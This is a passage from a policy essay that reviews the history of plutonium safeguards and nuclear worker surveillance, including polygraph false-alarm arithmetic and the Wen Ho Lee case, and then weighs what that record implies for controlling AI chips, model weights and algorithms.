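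The Flowers commission was worried about what might happen within fifty years in a country that had come to depend on plutonium, not about 1976 or even the following decade. It recommended that Britain not rely on plutonium for energy unless there was no reasonable alternative, and that the public debate the question before the government committed itself.

The energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that the government already took strict measures to protect plutonium (Hansard, 1976). By the following May, the government was promising to consider security when it planned and designed nuclear systems, partly to minimise any need for measures that might threaten civil liberties (Hansard, 1977). This was sensible, since a well-designed plant needs less surveillance of people.

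### A million workers or 20,000

The number of people the government would have to watch depended on the size of the industry. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, early participants in the debate had imagined an American industry in 2020 with 2,000 reactors, about 60 plutonium plants and over a million plutonium workers. By 1977, officials projected that the fuel cycle would employ 27,000 workers in the year 2000, at most 20,000 of whom would need a security clearance. About 13,000 of those would need a full investigation, in which officials question neighbours and former employers.

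Part of the drop from a million to 20,000 comes from comparing different years and groups. The larger number is for the whole plutonium workforce in 2020, while the smaller is for only those needing clearance in 2000. Expectations for nuclear power had also fallen sharply. A programme for 20,000 people would have been about a sixth the size of the Pentagon's reliability programme in 1975.

The analysts did not think the numbers settled the matter. People would disagree about whether 20,000 clearances were acceptable, and the number of workers is a poor guide to how many outsiders the police might watch.

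### Three answers to the plutonium question

The Office of Technology Assessment sorted the debate into three positions. Some wanted to reject plutonium recycling, some thought ordinary safeguards could make it acceptable, and others would accept it only if the public tolerated a small risk of theft to protect civil liberties.

The best argument for rejecting plutonium fuel was that legal limits on surveillance would not last. Congress might write them into the original law, but after one theft or a convincing blackmail threat the public would demand that the government drop them. The reply was that better engineering could make theft much less likely. Companies could put the reprocessing and fuel plants on one site, or keep the plutonium mixed with uranium so that nobody shipped it pure. If even a large armed gang could not get the material out, the police would have little reason to keep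 files on possible attackers.

Supporters of safeguards pointed out that a country doesn't shut its dams or reservoirs because terrorists might attack them. They also relied heavily on consent, arguing that because nobody had to work with plutonium, it was fair to ask those who did to accept background checks, as people in other sensitive jobs already did. But a worker may have little real choice in a small town where the plutonium plant is the main employer. Agreeing to a background check also doesn't mean agreeing to a lie detector test, and workers' consent doesn't cover outsiders whom the police might watch.

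Supporters of accepting some risk argued that managers who are told to prevent every theft will keep adding intrusive measures. They wanted Congress to rule out some measures in advance, even if those measures might catch a few more thieves. For each remaining problem, the regulator would choose the method that restricted people least. Lawyers advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had proposed such a test in 1975, based on how severe each intrusion was, how often it would happen and how many people it would affect. Critics replied that security officers always want tighter controls, and that independent watchdogs who work alongside them tend to adopt their outlook. An outraged public might also stop supporting the limits after a serious theft.

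This last position seems the most honest of the three, because no system could have prevented every theft. But it is also the most fragile, since it depends on voters staying calm when they are most frightened. The analysts thought each position was partly right, and that neither logic nor evidence could decide between them, because all three depended on guesses about how Americans and their government would behave in a crisis.

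### Who was actually watched

Kerr-McGee, which ran a plutonium fuel plant at Cimarron, Oklahoma, made its workers take lie-detector tests. Ayres reports that the company asked them whether they belonged to the union, had taken part in "anti-nuclear activities", had talked to newspaper reporters or had had an affair with another employee. It demoted those who refused the test and gave them menial jobs.

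These questions would have done little to find a thief. The company had its own reason to ask about reporters, because one of its workers, Karen Silkwood, had died in a car crash in November 1974 on her way to meet a reporter. She allegedly had information about safety violations at the plant. Kerr-McGee had also objected to the stricter security rules of 1973, so its concern about theft seems to have been selective.

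West Germany's domestic security service bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a director of Interatom, which was developing a fast breeder reactor, because it suspected him of contact with terrorists. It had some reason to be nervous, because his acquaintance Hans-Joachim Klein took part in the attack on oil ministers in Vienna in December 1975. Neue Justiz (1977), an East German law journal, says that officers tapped Traube's phone and checked his mail but found nothing solid. They still broke into his home around New Year 1976 and planted a microphone.

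Traube lost his job, although nobody ever showed that he had helped terrorists. A West German magazine exposed the bugging in February 1977 and the government admitted it, so the story does not depend on the East German journal, which had a motive to embarrass West Germany. That December, members of parliament were still asking whether someone had paid for the leaked secret files (Deutscher Bundestag, 1977). The interior minister resigned the following year, partly because of the affair.

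Police and power companies also watched people who had no access to nuclear material at all. Speth and colleagues cite a newspaper report from August 1974 that Texas state police kept files on opponents of nuclear power. The police said that some of them might sabotage power lines, but would not disclose the evidence. Diamond gives several later cases:

- From 1977 the Los Angeles police infiltrated anti-nuclear groups, and one of their agents became president of a committee on nuclear information.
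- Georgia Power admitted in 1977 that it had an intelligence programme with nine full-time investigators and a budget of $750,000 a year.
- Pacific Gas & Electric paid a detective firm $214,000 during the 1970s to monitor what the company called "terrorist groups".

This spying by power companies and police was a real abuse, and the targets were mostly ordinary protesters. But it is weak evidence that plutonium fuel forces a government to watch the public, because the companies ran or were building ordinary uranium-fuelled power stations. The courts were less passive than Ayres had feared. After it emerged that police had infiltrated and provoked a group of demonstrators at the Diablo Canyon power station, California's supreme court threw out trespassing charges against fifty of them.

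### Why the United States gave up recycling

President Gerald Ford announced in October 1976 that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable. *The Windscale Inquiry* (Parker, 1978) reports that his successor, Jimmy Carter, deferred commercial reprocessing and recycling indefinitely on 7 April 1977. Both presidents were mainly worried about other countries. India's test had shown that reprocessing could lead to a nuclear explosive, and the United States could hardly ask others to give it up while American companies were expanding it.

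Commercial reprocessing was also in trouble. The only private reprocessing plant to have operated in the United States closed for enlargement in 1972 and never reopened. In 1974 General Electric said that its new plant in Illinois might never work and that the company would lose most of its investment. President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company built a plant, because uranium had proved plentiful and utilities were cancelling reactors. Even without Carter's decision, recycling on the scale Ayres had feared would probably not have happened.

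Civil liberties seem to have had little to do with the outcome. The Office of Technology Assessment had predicted that Americans would decide about plutonium as a "total package" and that arguments about liberty would mostly reinforce existing opinions. The United States never found out whether a plutonium industry would have led to the surveillance that Ayres and Barton predicted.

Giving up plutonium fuel did not spare nuclear workers from screening. In March 1977, a month before Carter's announcement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed security clearances for about 6,000 employees at ordinary reactors, mainly to prevent sabotage. By 2003 its drug-testing rules covered about five times as many power-plant workers as would have needed clearance in a plutonium industry, although most of them faced lighter checks than a full investigation.

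### Britain, France and Japan

Other countries did not follow Carter. Japan had spent nearly three billion dollars over two decades on nuclear research, expecting to reuse its plutonium. Its science minister, Sosuke Uno, said reserving the technology for states with nuclear weapons would be "contrary to the spirit" of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Britain, Parker held a hundred days of public hearings on a large new reprocessing plant at Windscale, now Sellafield, and recommended that the government approve it. The plant ran from 1994 to 2018.

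Britain did strengthen its nuclear police, which according to Diamond grew from 400 to 600 officers between 1976 and 1979. It was the only British police force with automatic weapons, and its chief answered to no elected body. There was also some spying on protesters. New Statesman (1985) reported that detectives investigating the murder of Hilda Murrell, an anti-nuclear campaigner, had questioned private investigators about surveillance of opponents of nuclear power. But the main dispute at the time was over a new uranium-fuelled reactor, so plutonium was again not the obvious cause of the spying.

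France has taken plutonium recycling furthest. Armed escorts accompany lorries carrying plutonium from La Hague, on the Normandy coast, to a fuel plant in the south, and about twenty reactors use the mixed fuel made there. The security was not intrusive enough to stop Greenpeace from working out a route and blocking one of the lorries in 2003. In 2006 a private firm working for the French power company EDF hacked a Greenpeace official's computer. EDF denied ordering the hacking, and an appeal court cleared EDF in 2013.

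Japan is the clearest exception to Ayres's argument. It had plutonium plants, but as late as 2014 its law did not require even background checks on nuclear workers, the first step he thought necessary. The regulator introduced checks a few years later, under pressure from the United States. Japan's earlier choice may have been careless, but it shows that a government can handle plutonium and simply accept more risk from insiders.

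The fifty years that worried Flowers ended in 2026, and none of the three countries has put the public under general surveillance because of plutonium. All three have expanded their security powers since 2001, but mainly because of other kinds of terrorism. Security services don't publish lists of the people they watch, so they may have monitored suspected plutonium thieves more than outsiders know.

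The prediction failed partly because the industry stayed small. Fast breeders never became a commercial success, and only a few sites handle separated plutonium. Britain has accumulated about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, more than 17,000 significant quantities, but nearly all of it is in guarded stores at Sellafield. The number of people a government has to vet seems to depend much more on the number of sites and shipments than on the amount of plutonium.

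Ayres's predictions about city searches and martial law have not been tested. As far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen a bomb's worth of plutonium in Britain, France or Japan.

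## Watching a small workforce and watching the public

American nuclear employers check the health, debts and drinking of tens of thousands of people. In 1977, *The Non-State Adversary* reported that commentators disagreed about how unusual this was. Some thought that protecting plutonium would differ only in degree from guarding gold or scanning airline passengers. Others thought it would differ in kind, because it would be more intense and permanent and would put more outsiders under surveillance. The same disagreement arises when people compare monitoring nuclear workers with monitoring the public.

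### Five differences

The most obvious difference is size. The Pentagon's reliability programme covered 66,510 people in 1990, while the United States now has roughly 260 million adults, about 3,900 for each person in the programme. This difference of degree is politically important because when the watched group is small, nearly all judges, journalists and voters are outside it and can object to abuses without worrying about their own files.

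Nuclear workers also consent to the monitoring and can end most of it by resigning, an option the public doesn't have. A specialist can lose a lot by resigning, though. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a study for the Energy Department, points out that rejecting a nuclear physicist probably harms both sides more than rejecting an airport baggage screener, because the physicist has trained for years and is harder to replace.

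A worker who loses certification gets written reasons and a review, while someone the police quietly suspect may never learn of it and so cannot appeal. Officials' options when they cannot prove a suspicion also differ, and this seems closer to a difference in kind. An employer can take away a worker's access to plutonium, and the worker may lose his job but not his freedom. An ordinary citizen has no such access to lose, so the police must arrest him, keep watching him or leave him alone.

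Employers also have much better evidence than anyone watching the public. A supervisor sees a technician every day and knows what the job requires. There is no innocent explanation for a technician carrying uranium to his car, but people nearly always have innocent reasons for reading about reactor physics. Mass checks work best when they look for a particular object, as airport scanners do, rather than for bad intentions.

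Finally, investigating everyone properly would cost too much. The Dutch plan for screening researchers apparently worked out at about €1,900 a person, so 260 million checks would cost nearly €500 billion. Automatic surveillance could be far cheaper. Bostrom imagines a wearable monitor that costs about $140 per person per year, or $36 billion a year for 260 million people. But somebody would still have to investigate the people it flagged.

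### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Liars tend to react, but so do honest people who are nervous. The National Research Council calculated what would happen if a laboratory tested all 10,000 of its employees, ten of whom were spies.

The calculation assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person 90% of the time. The committee thought real polygraph screening was less accurate than that.

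If examiners set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16%, also fail. Of the 1,606 people who fail, only about one in 200 is a spy. A more lenient setting reduces the false alarms to 39 but catches only two spies.

Suppose a government gives the same test to 260 million adults, ten of whom are planning a nuclear attack. The suspicious setting still catches eight of them, but it also flags about 41.6 million innocent people. If one investigator needs a week to clear each suspect, clearing everyone within a year would take 35 investigators for the laboratory and about 900,000 for the public. Even the lenient setting would flag about a million people and find only two of the ten planners.

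A simple formula explains the difference:

innocent people flagged per offender caught = (false-alarm rate ÷ detection rate) × (innocent people ÷ offenders)

Dividing a false-alarm rate of 16% by a detection rate of 80% gives 0.2. Multiplying that by the number of innocent people per offender gives the expected number of false alarms for each offender detected. This number therefore depends on how rare offenders are, and not directly on the size of the group.

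| People tested | Offenders | Caught | Innocent people flagged | Flagged per offender caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| 10,000 employees | 20 | 16 | 1,600 | 100 |
| 10,000 employees | 300 | 240 | 1,550 | 6 |
| 10,000 criminal suspects | 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 0.2 |
| 260 million adults | 10 | 8 | 41.6 million | 5.2 million |
| 260 million adults | 260 | 208 | 41.6 million | 200,000 |
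| 260 million adults | 260,000 | 208,000 | 41.5 million | 200 |

The row with 300 offenders resembles the Pentagon's reliability programme, which removed about 3% of its people in 1990. A mediocre test is much more useful for finding problems this common, such as drug use, than for finding spies.

In the last row, offenders are as common as in the laboratory, so each suspect is just as likely to be guilty. But the test would miss 52,000 offenders, and if even one of them could destroy a city, catching the other 208,000 would not be enough.

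### A better test, or a second one

Suppose a test still caught eight offenders in ten but wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 1,000. It would be excellent at the laboratory, where it would flag about ten loyal employees along with the eight spies. Among 260 million adults, it would flag 260,000 innocent people to find eight offenders. The committee knew of no lie detector that outperformed the polygraph, let alone one this good.

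A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of those in the first. If everyone who fails the first test takes another with the same error rates, about 256 loyal employees and six spies remain under suspicion. Among the public, a second test would leave about 6.7 million innocent people under suspicion. After seven independent checks, about 700 would remain, and the tests would have wrongly cleared eight of the ten offenders.

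Positive results are hard to check independently. A person who fails one polygraph because of nerves will probably fail the next. Doctors who use an imperfect screening test usually have a more accurate one for patients who test positive, but as the National Research Council notes, the polygraph has no such follow-up. Investigators at a laboratory can turn to travel records, computer logs and colleagues, but there would be far less evidence to check for most of the 41.6 million.

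In practice, American agencies have avoided mass false alarms by using lenient settings. Of 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs that the Defense Department reported in 2001, only 290 (3%) produced significant reactions or admissions. The National Research Council concluded that most serious spies would pass such tests. It thought polygraphs might still deter people or prompt confessions, but warned that officials tended to treat anyone who passed as cleared. Stricter settings can leave many employees under unresolved suspicion. The CIA once had several hundred such cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years.

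### Wen Ho Lee

In the mid-1990s the US Energy Department suspected that China had obtained secrets about the W88, an American nuclear warhead. In 1996 its investigators told the FBI that the "most logical suspects" were Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American engineer at Los Alamos, and his wife Sylvia, a secretary.

Investigators had grounds for looking at Lee because the FBI had intercepted his call in the early 1980s to a scientist it suspected of spying. But Lee later helped the FBI with that case, and his wife informed on Chinese visitors for the bureau from 1985 to 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). The Attorney General's Review Team, which later examined the investigation, found that the Energy Department's report had misled the FBI into concentrating on the couple, and that the FBI should have checked it. Robert Vrooman, the former head of counterintelligence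 at Los Alamos, said that a detailed description of the warhead had gone to 548 recipients in government, the armed forces and industry.

Specialists disagreed about whether the charts from Lee's December 1998 polygraph test showed that he was lying. The contractor that tested him for the Energy Department reported that he had passed. He failed an FBI test in February 1999. On 7 March FBI agents told him he had failed the December test as well, and threatened him with execution. The Congressional Research Service calls the agents' statement false, but the Attorney General's Review Team says that the contractor had misread the charts and that both the department's polygraph manager and the FBI rejected its reading.

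Los Alamos fired Lee the next day. Investigators then discovered that he had copied a large amount of nuclear weapons data onto tapes. In December 1999 prosecutors charged him with 59 offences, 39 of which carried a possible life sentence, but none was for espionage. Judge James Parker refused bail, and Lee was kept in solitary confinement for all but one hour a week, when he could see his family.

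The case looked much weaker by August 2000. An FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony about Lee at the first bail hearing. John Richter, a weapons expert, testified that 99% of the downloaded information was publicly available, though he also said he wanted Lee acquitted. On 13 September Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping defence information without authorisation, the government dropped the other 58 counts, and he went free after 278 days in jail.

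The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000) records that Parker apologised to Lee for the "unfair manner" in which the government had held him. Parker also told Lee that his crime was serious and that 278 days in custody was not an unjust punishment. It remains unclear why Lee made the tapes. He said he had thrown them away, and FBI agents who searched a landfill reportedly found none.

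The investigation was harsh on Lee and bad at protecting secrets. For nearly the whole investigation, he could enter a vault with 50,000 classified documents and use computers that held the most sensitive weapons data. In August 1997 the FBI's director told the Energy Department not to leave Lee's access in place for the sake of the investigation, but the department did not act until December 1998. Lee made one of the most important tapes in 1997. The Attorney General's Review Team thinks the FBI could lawfully have searched his computer files at any time from 1996. That search, or an earlier limit on his access, would have improved security more than the polygraphs did.

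### Did investigators choose Lee because of his ancestry?

Vrooman swore that investigators had failed to look at others "because Lee is ethnic Chinese", according to The Nation's *Trulock Is Source of Botched Lee Case*. Charles Washington, a former acting head of counterintelligence at the Energy Department, also thought Lee's race was the reason. Vrooman counted 15 people who had done nuclear weapons research and visited China but were not on the department's list of 12 suspects.

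The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Official Denies Bias in Los Alamos Spy Case* (1999) reports that Notra Trulock, who had led the department's inquiry, denied any bias and said that nine of the 12 were white. Trulock was defending his own work, and the energy secretary had recommended disciplining Vrooman over the case, so neither man was a neutral witness. One investigator had proposed in 1995 to start with American citizens of Chinese heritage, but his colleagues apparently never carried out that plan. The Attorney General's Review Team found the accusations of racial bias without merit.

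Lee's supporters also complained of a double standard. John Deutch, a former CIA director, had reportedly kept 17,000 pages of classified files on home computers that he also used to go online. The Justice Department at first decided not to prosecute him. Others replied that the two men had different intentions.

The evidence does not show why the inquiry concentrated on Lee, though careless work could explain much of it. It is clearer that suspicion spread to people unconnected to the case. In January 2000 an Energy Department task force reported that "an atmosphere of distrust and suspicion was common" at the sites it visited, and that managers and colleagues were questioning the loyalty of Asian American staff. According to Glanz (2001), in *Investigation Finds No Bias Against Asians in U.S. Labs*, the department's inspector general found no bias the following year, which seemed to contradict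 much of the earlier report. Both reports could be partly right, since colleagues can treat people with suspicion even if official decisions are fair.

Paul Moore, who ran the FBI's counterintelligence work against China for twenty years, said that China concentrated on recruiting Chinese Americans. Suppose he was right, and 1,000 of the laboratory's 10,000 employees are Chinese American, including five of its ten spies. Testing only those 1,000 would catch four spies and flag about 159 innocent people, or about 40 for each spy caught, compared with 200 if every employee were tested.

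So profiling could make the search more efficient, but it would miss the other five spies, and everyone falsely accused would belong to one ethnic group. The National Research Council cites evidence that honest members of stigmatised groups can react to a polygraph much as liars do, so the true number of false alarms might well be higher than 159.

### Did the law contain the damage?

Defenders of workforce screening can reply that the damage was limited and the country noticed it. Lee had good lawyers, and the National Academy of Sciences protested on his behalf. Parker ordered the government to hand over documents that might show whether it had singled Lee out. The House and Senate each passed a resolution against prejudice towards Asian Americans. Scientists could also refuse to work at the laboratories, and two scholarly organisations urged Asian Americans to do so, according to Democracy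 Now!'s *Downloading While Asian*. People under general surveillance could not organise such a boycott.

But the law worked slowly. Lee spent nine months in jail before the government agreed to release him, and because of the plea agreement, the government never had to produce the documents. Legal protection also depended on such cases being rare. Parker held a three-day bail hearing for Lee, and no court system could do that for millions of suspects.

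In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, recommended polygraph screening only for laboratory staff with access to the most sensitive secrets. Screening fewer people would reduce the number of false accusations. But as the National Research Council explained when it discussed a similar proposal for the FBI, it would not make the test any fairer to the people who still had to take it.

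Scrutiny has sometimes spread beyond the nuclear workforce, even though that workforce is small. Examples include the spying on American anti-nuclear protesters, the Dutch ban on Iranian students and Iran's hunt for informants. Having few workers to watch seems to make restraint easier, but independent courts and a free press still have to enforce it.

### When nobody can list the people with access

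The small-workforce model requires a list of everyone who could misuse the technology. The manager of a plutonium store can make this list, tell the people on it the rules, and cancel the pass of anyone who breaks them. This is possible because few places have plutonium and few people can enter them.

Secret knowledge is harder to manage this way. The W88 description went to 548 recipients, some of them organisations with many possible readers. Experts such as Mahmood keep their knowledge after they retire.

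Investigators can sometimes list possible suspects after a crime. After anthrax spores killed several Americans in 2001, the National Research Council suggested that investigators might screen people who had had access to anthrax at American biological weapons facilities. They could ask about details that only someone able to make that grade of anthrax would know. If anyone could have made the anthrax at home, investigators would have had no such group to question.

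The model can become unworkable long before everyone has access. Suppose the number of people who could cause a disaster rises from 10,000 to a million. If only ten of them are offenders, the test described above flags 20,000 innocent people for each offender it catches. If the number of offenders rises in proportion, the test still flags 200 innocent people for each offender it catches, but it misses 200 offenders instead of two.

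Governments can keep the list of people they watch short as long as one requirement for a nuclear weapon, such as fissile material, is scarce. If the material became easy to make, they would have to list everyone who knew how to use it, including students, retired engineers and people who had taught themselves. If the skill became common too, they would have to list everybody, and they could no longer stop anyone by taking away their access.

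## What the record implies for controlling AI chips and other chokepoints

Some writers on artificial intelligence want governments to control advanced computer chips much as they control fissile material. Companies train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If nobody can train a dangerous model without thousands of these chips, a government that controls them might not need to watch programmers, students or anyone else.

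### The case for controlling chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the comparison most directly, urging governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". It argues that computing power largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used in training and models' scores on standard tests. Algorithms and data are intangible, but officials can license and trace chips. Under the proposal, sellers would need a licence that names the recipient and any planned resale. A chip could also calculate which country it was in by timing signals from several landmarks, and shut down if smuggled across a border.

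*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues that this makes AI chips far more manageable than uranium, because manufacturers can build security into them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, comes closest to proposing a strategy that controls only the chokepoint. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he complained that too many plans to save the world give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He proposed "d/acc", or speeding up defensive technologies, such as air filters against epidemics, without centralising control. In *d/acc* (2025), he added a fallback if legal liability for harm proved too weak, which was the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

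Under one version of Buterin's plan, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permit every week. The permit would cover all the chips or none, so a government could not easily exempt its own army. Buterin would leave consumer devices alone, because he wants to avoid "spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops".

Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that governments collect information on the professional activities of rival developers' scientists, and they say that hacking Slack or an iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' projects. Like Allison and Chesney, they treat the chokepoint as the best place to intervene but not the only one.

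### Chips compared with fissile material

Five properties make fissile material easier to control. AI chips share some of them, while model weights and algorithms share almost none.

| Property | Fissile material | AI chips | Weights and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Yes | Few makers, but millions of chips | No, if someone publishes them |
| Slow to make | Yes | Yes, for anyone who has to build the factories | Slow to develop, quick to copy |
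| Measurable | Yes, with some error | Easy to count, but hard to check how people use them | No |
| Consumed in use | Yes, in a bomb | No | No |
| Hard to copy | Yes | Yes | No |

The supply chain for chips is even narrower than the one for uranium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates a worldwide halt to work on AI far more capable than people. It describes a supply chain in which Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. China is building its own supply chain, which already makes some notable chips.

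But the chips themselves are not rare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024 alone. The draft treaty would require anyone with more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total, to keep them in a monitored facility. Two million chips would make 125,000 sets of 16. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips but might find it quite difficult to locate one with fewer than 100.

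Inspectors can count chips more accurately than plutonium, because chips are separate items like fuel assemblies, but finding out how the owners use them is harder. A count should reveal that a state has removed declared plutonium to make a bomb, but it won't reveal that a company has trained a forbidden model on chips that never left the building. Von Knebel notes in *Case Study* that the IAEA organises its safeguards around materials rather than activities. Inspectors of AI chips would have to check activities too, so Scher and colleagues want them on site continuously, measuring power use and repeating some of the declared calculations.

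A bomb also destroys its fissile material, so a second bomb needs a new supply. Chips that have trained one model can train another the next day, and their owner can rent them over the internet to a customer abroad. But AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, while plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. So a smuggler's stock of chips would fall behind fairly soon if governments cut off the supply.

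As traded goods, AI chips are more like the spark gaps that Asher Karni bought for Pakistan than like uranium, because most buyers are legitimate. In a case that American prosecutors made public in December 2025, a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's advanced chips. They had falsified paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, and training a leading model takes thousands.

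Built-in security might make smuggled chips useless, but the technology is not ready. Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates could add location checks without redesigning the chips. Scher and colleagues reply that an owner could refuse the update or exploit flaws that current security features probably have. Their reply seems right when the owner is a government that employs experts to break into the chips. Location checks would be more useful against a small dealer.

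### Weights and algorithms

A large model may have a trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a portable drive. A thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so no inventory will show a loss. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that protecting weights means dealing with insiders. Even with perfect control of chips, a company with a dangerous secret model would need to know which employees could copy it and whether it could trust them.

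Many developers publish their models' weights anyway. Scher and colleagues estimate that two of these "open-weight" models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. In late 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest public ones. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can take them back. But running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, so chip controls can still limit how much someone does with a copy.

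Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval above 10²². If the trend continued, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval.

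Small groups of chips would become more dangerous in the same way. If an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, the 16 that anyone could keep unmonitored would need about two years to do 10²⁴ calculations. After three more years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in less than a month. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, which equals roughly two years of average progress.

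Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. That seems too fast for training if algorithms keep improving threefold a year. A laptop that does 10¹³ useful calculations a second would need about 3,000 years for a training run of 10²⁴ calculations, and five years of better algorithms would reduce this to 13 years. Faster laptops would help, but probably not enough. However, algorithms may improve faster than they have in the past, because AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

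DNA synthesis is another proposed chokepoint. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for the genes of known pathogens, and Hendrycks and colleagues offer this screening as a model for AI companies. Buterin wrote in 2023 that someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the DNA within five days. Screening works only while people have to order from a company that does it. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's advice to "think twice" before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines, which could let more laboratories make their own DNA. Unlike plutonium, a virus also copies itself once someone has made it. Screening companies often check the customer as well as the sequence, so this control already involves watching people to some extent.

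### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation as a model for AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling, so keeping AI in a few hands would take unprecedented international cooperation. They also argue that success would create single points of failure. They would rather strengthen the defences that an attacker with AI would have to overcome, such as computer security.

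Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against. Even if defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may be ahead for a time. The critics' argument seems strongest for hacking, where defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them. It is weaker for an engineered epidemic, since a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software update.

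Someone who fears AI more than Narayanan and Kapoor do can also object to the comparison. Von Knebel describes the history of safeguards as a series of failures, each followed by stronger measures. Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990, and the IAEA could learn from that failure because Iraq did not yet have a bomb. Scher and colleagues think a mistake with superintelligent AI could be the last one, so they want limits that work before anyone trains a dangerous model. If they are right, AI inspectors could not improve by trial and error as nuclear inspectors have.

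### Three readings of the nuclear record

Supporters of chip controls can argue that nuclear nonproliferation worked mainly by controlling fissile material. Al-Qaeda could not make its own, and Britain, France and Japan handled plutonium without general surveillance of the public. By this argument, governments should focus on chip factories, export licences and data centres, and leave researchers alone.

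But accountancy failed to detect Smirnov's thefts at Podolsk and Libya's centrifuge programme. The reading is also useful for AI only if chips remain as necessary to AI as fissile material is to nuclear weapons, which is doubtful because computing needs are falling.

Others could argue that material control worked only because governments also vetted workers and recruited spies, citing the informants inside the Khan network and Taiwan's programme. If so, governments should screen people with access to model weights, protect those who report violations and spy on secret AI projects.

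The record doesn't show that nuclear material is secure only when the people with access to it are watched. Japan apparently didn't lose enough plutonium for a bomb in the decades before it required background checks, and nobody knows how much security American screening added beyond locks and guards. Watching people also harmed some of them, including Wen Ho Lee, and AI companies could repeat that harm without gaining much security.

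The remaining possibility is that the controls bought time until knowledge spread. Buterin takes roughly this view. He calls nuclear nonproliferation a success "so far" but says that holding technology back "cannot work forever", and he describes his own chip limit as a stopgap. Governments that agree should use the delay to prepare, for example by improving computer security and defences against epidemics.

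The nuclear record applies only partly to AI chips. Knowledge of bomb design had spread widely by the 1990s, but fissile material was still hard to make, so controls on it kept working. A limit on chips would probably lose its effect much sooner. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would make up for a 90% cut in computing power in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. It might take longer, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

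So it matters how much time people need. A year or two might be enough for some of the defences Buterin wants. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last decades, because nobody knows how to make superintelligent AI safe. A limit on chips alone could not last that long unless progress in algorithms slowed, which is why they also want to restrict research.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

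Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check whether a country is keeping an agreement on large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to them. The other three use people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

In a whistleblower programme, employees could privately read some of what their employer had told the inspectors, so they could spot false statements. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer or a government to silence them. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards. Interviews can also reveal what employees try to hide, because colleagues who lie have to keep their stories consistent. Inspectors would ask only about agreed topics, to protect trade secrets. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker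 and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

These methods depend on how many people it takes to build a leading model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person on a team of 287 independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is 94%. For a team of 20, it is 18%.

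The assumption of independence can fail badly, as it did in Iraq. The thousands of people in its nuclear programme all feared the same regime, and apparently none of them exposed the calutrons before the 1991 war. A government could also reduce the risk of exposure by choosing a small, loyal team, and automation makes small teams more practical. Baker and colleagues expect that people would still be involved in some tasks, such as building and maintaining data centres, but those workers may not know what the chips are calculating.

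Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, as it did with North Korea's disguised waste sites. They suggest that smaller countries could rely on the great powers to watch each other, since the United States and China would each have their own reasons to catch the other cheating. That would help only if the government that discovered a violation was willing to reveal it, and the United States was unwilling to do so when Pakistan was building its bomb.

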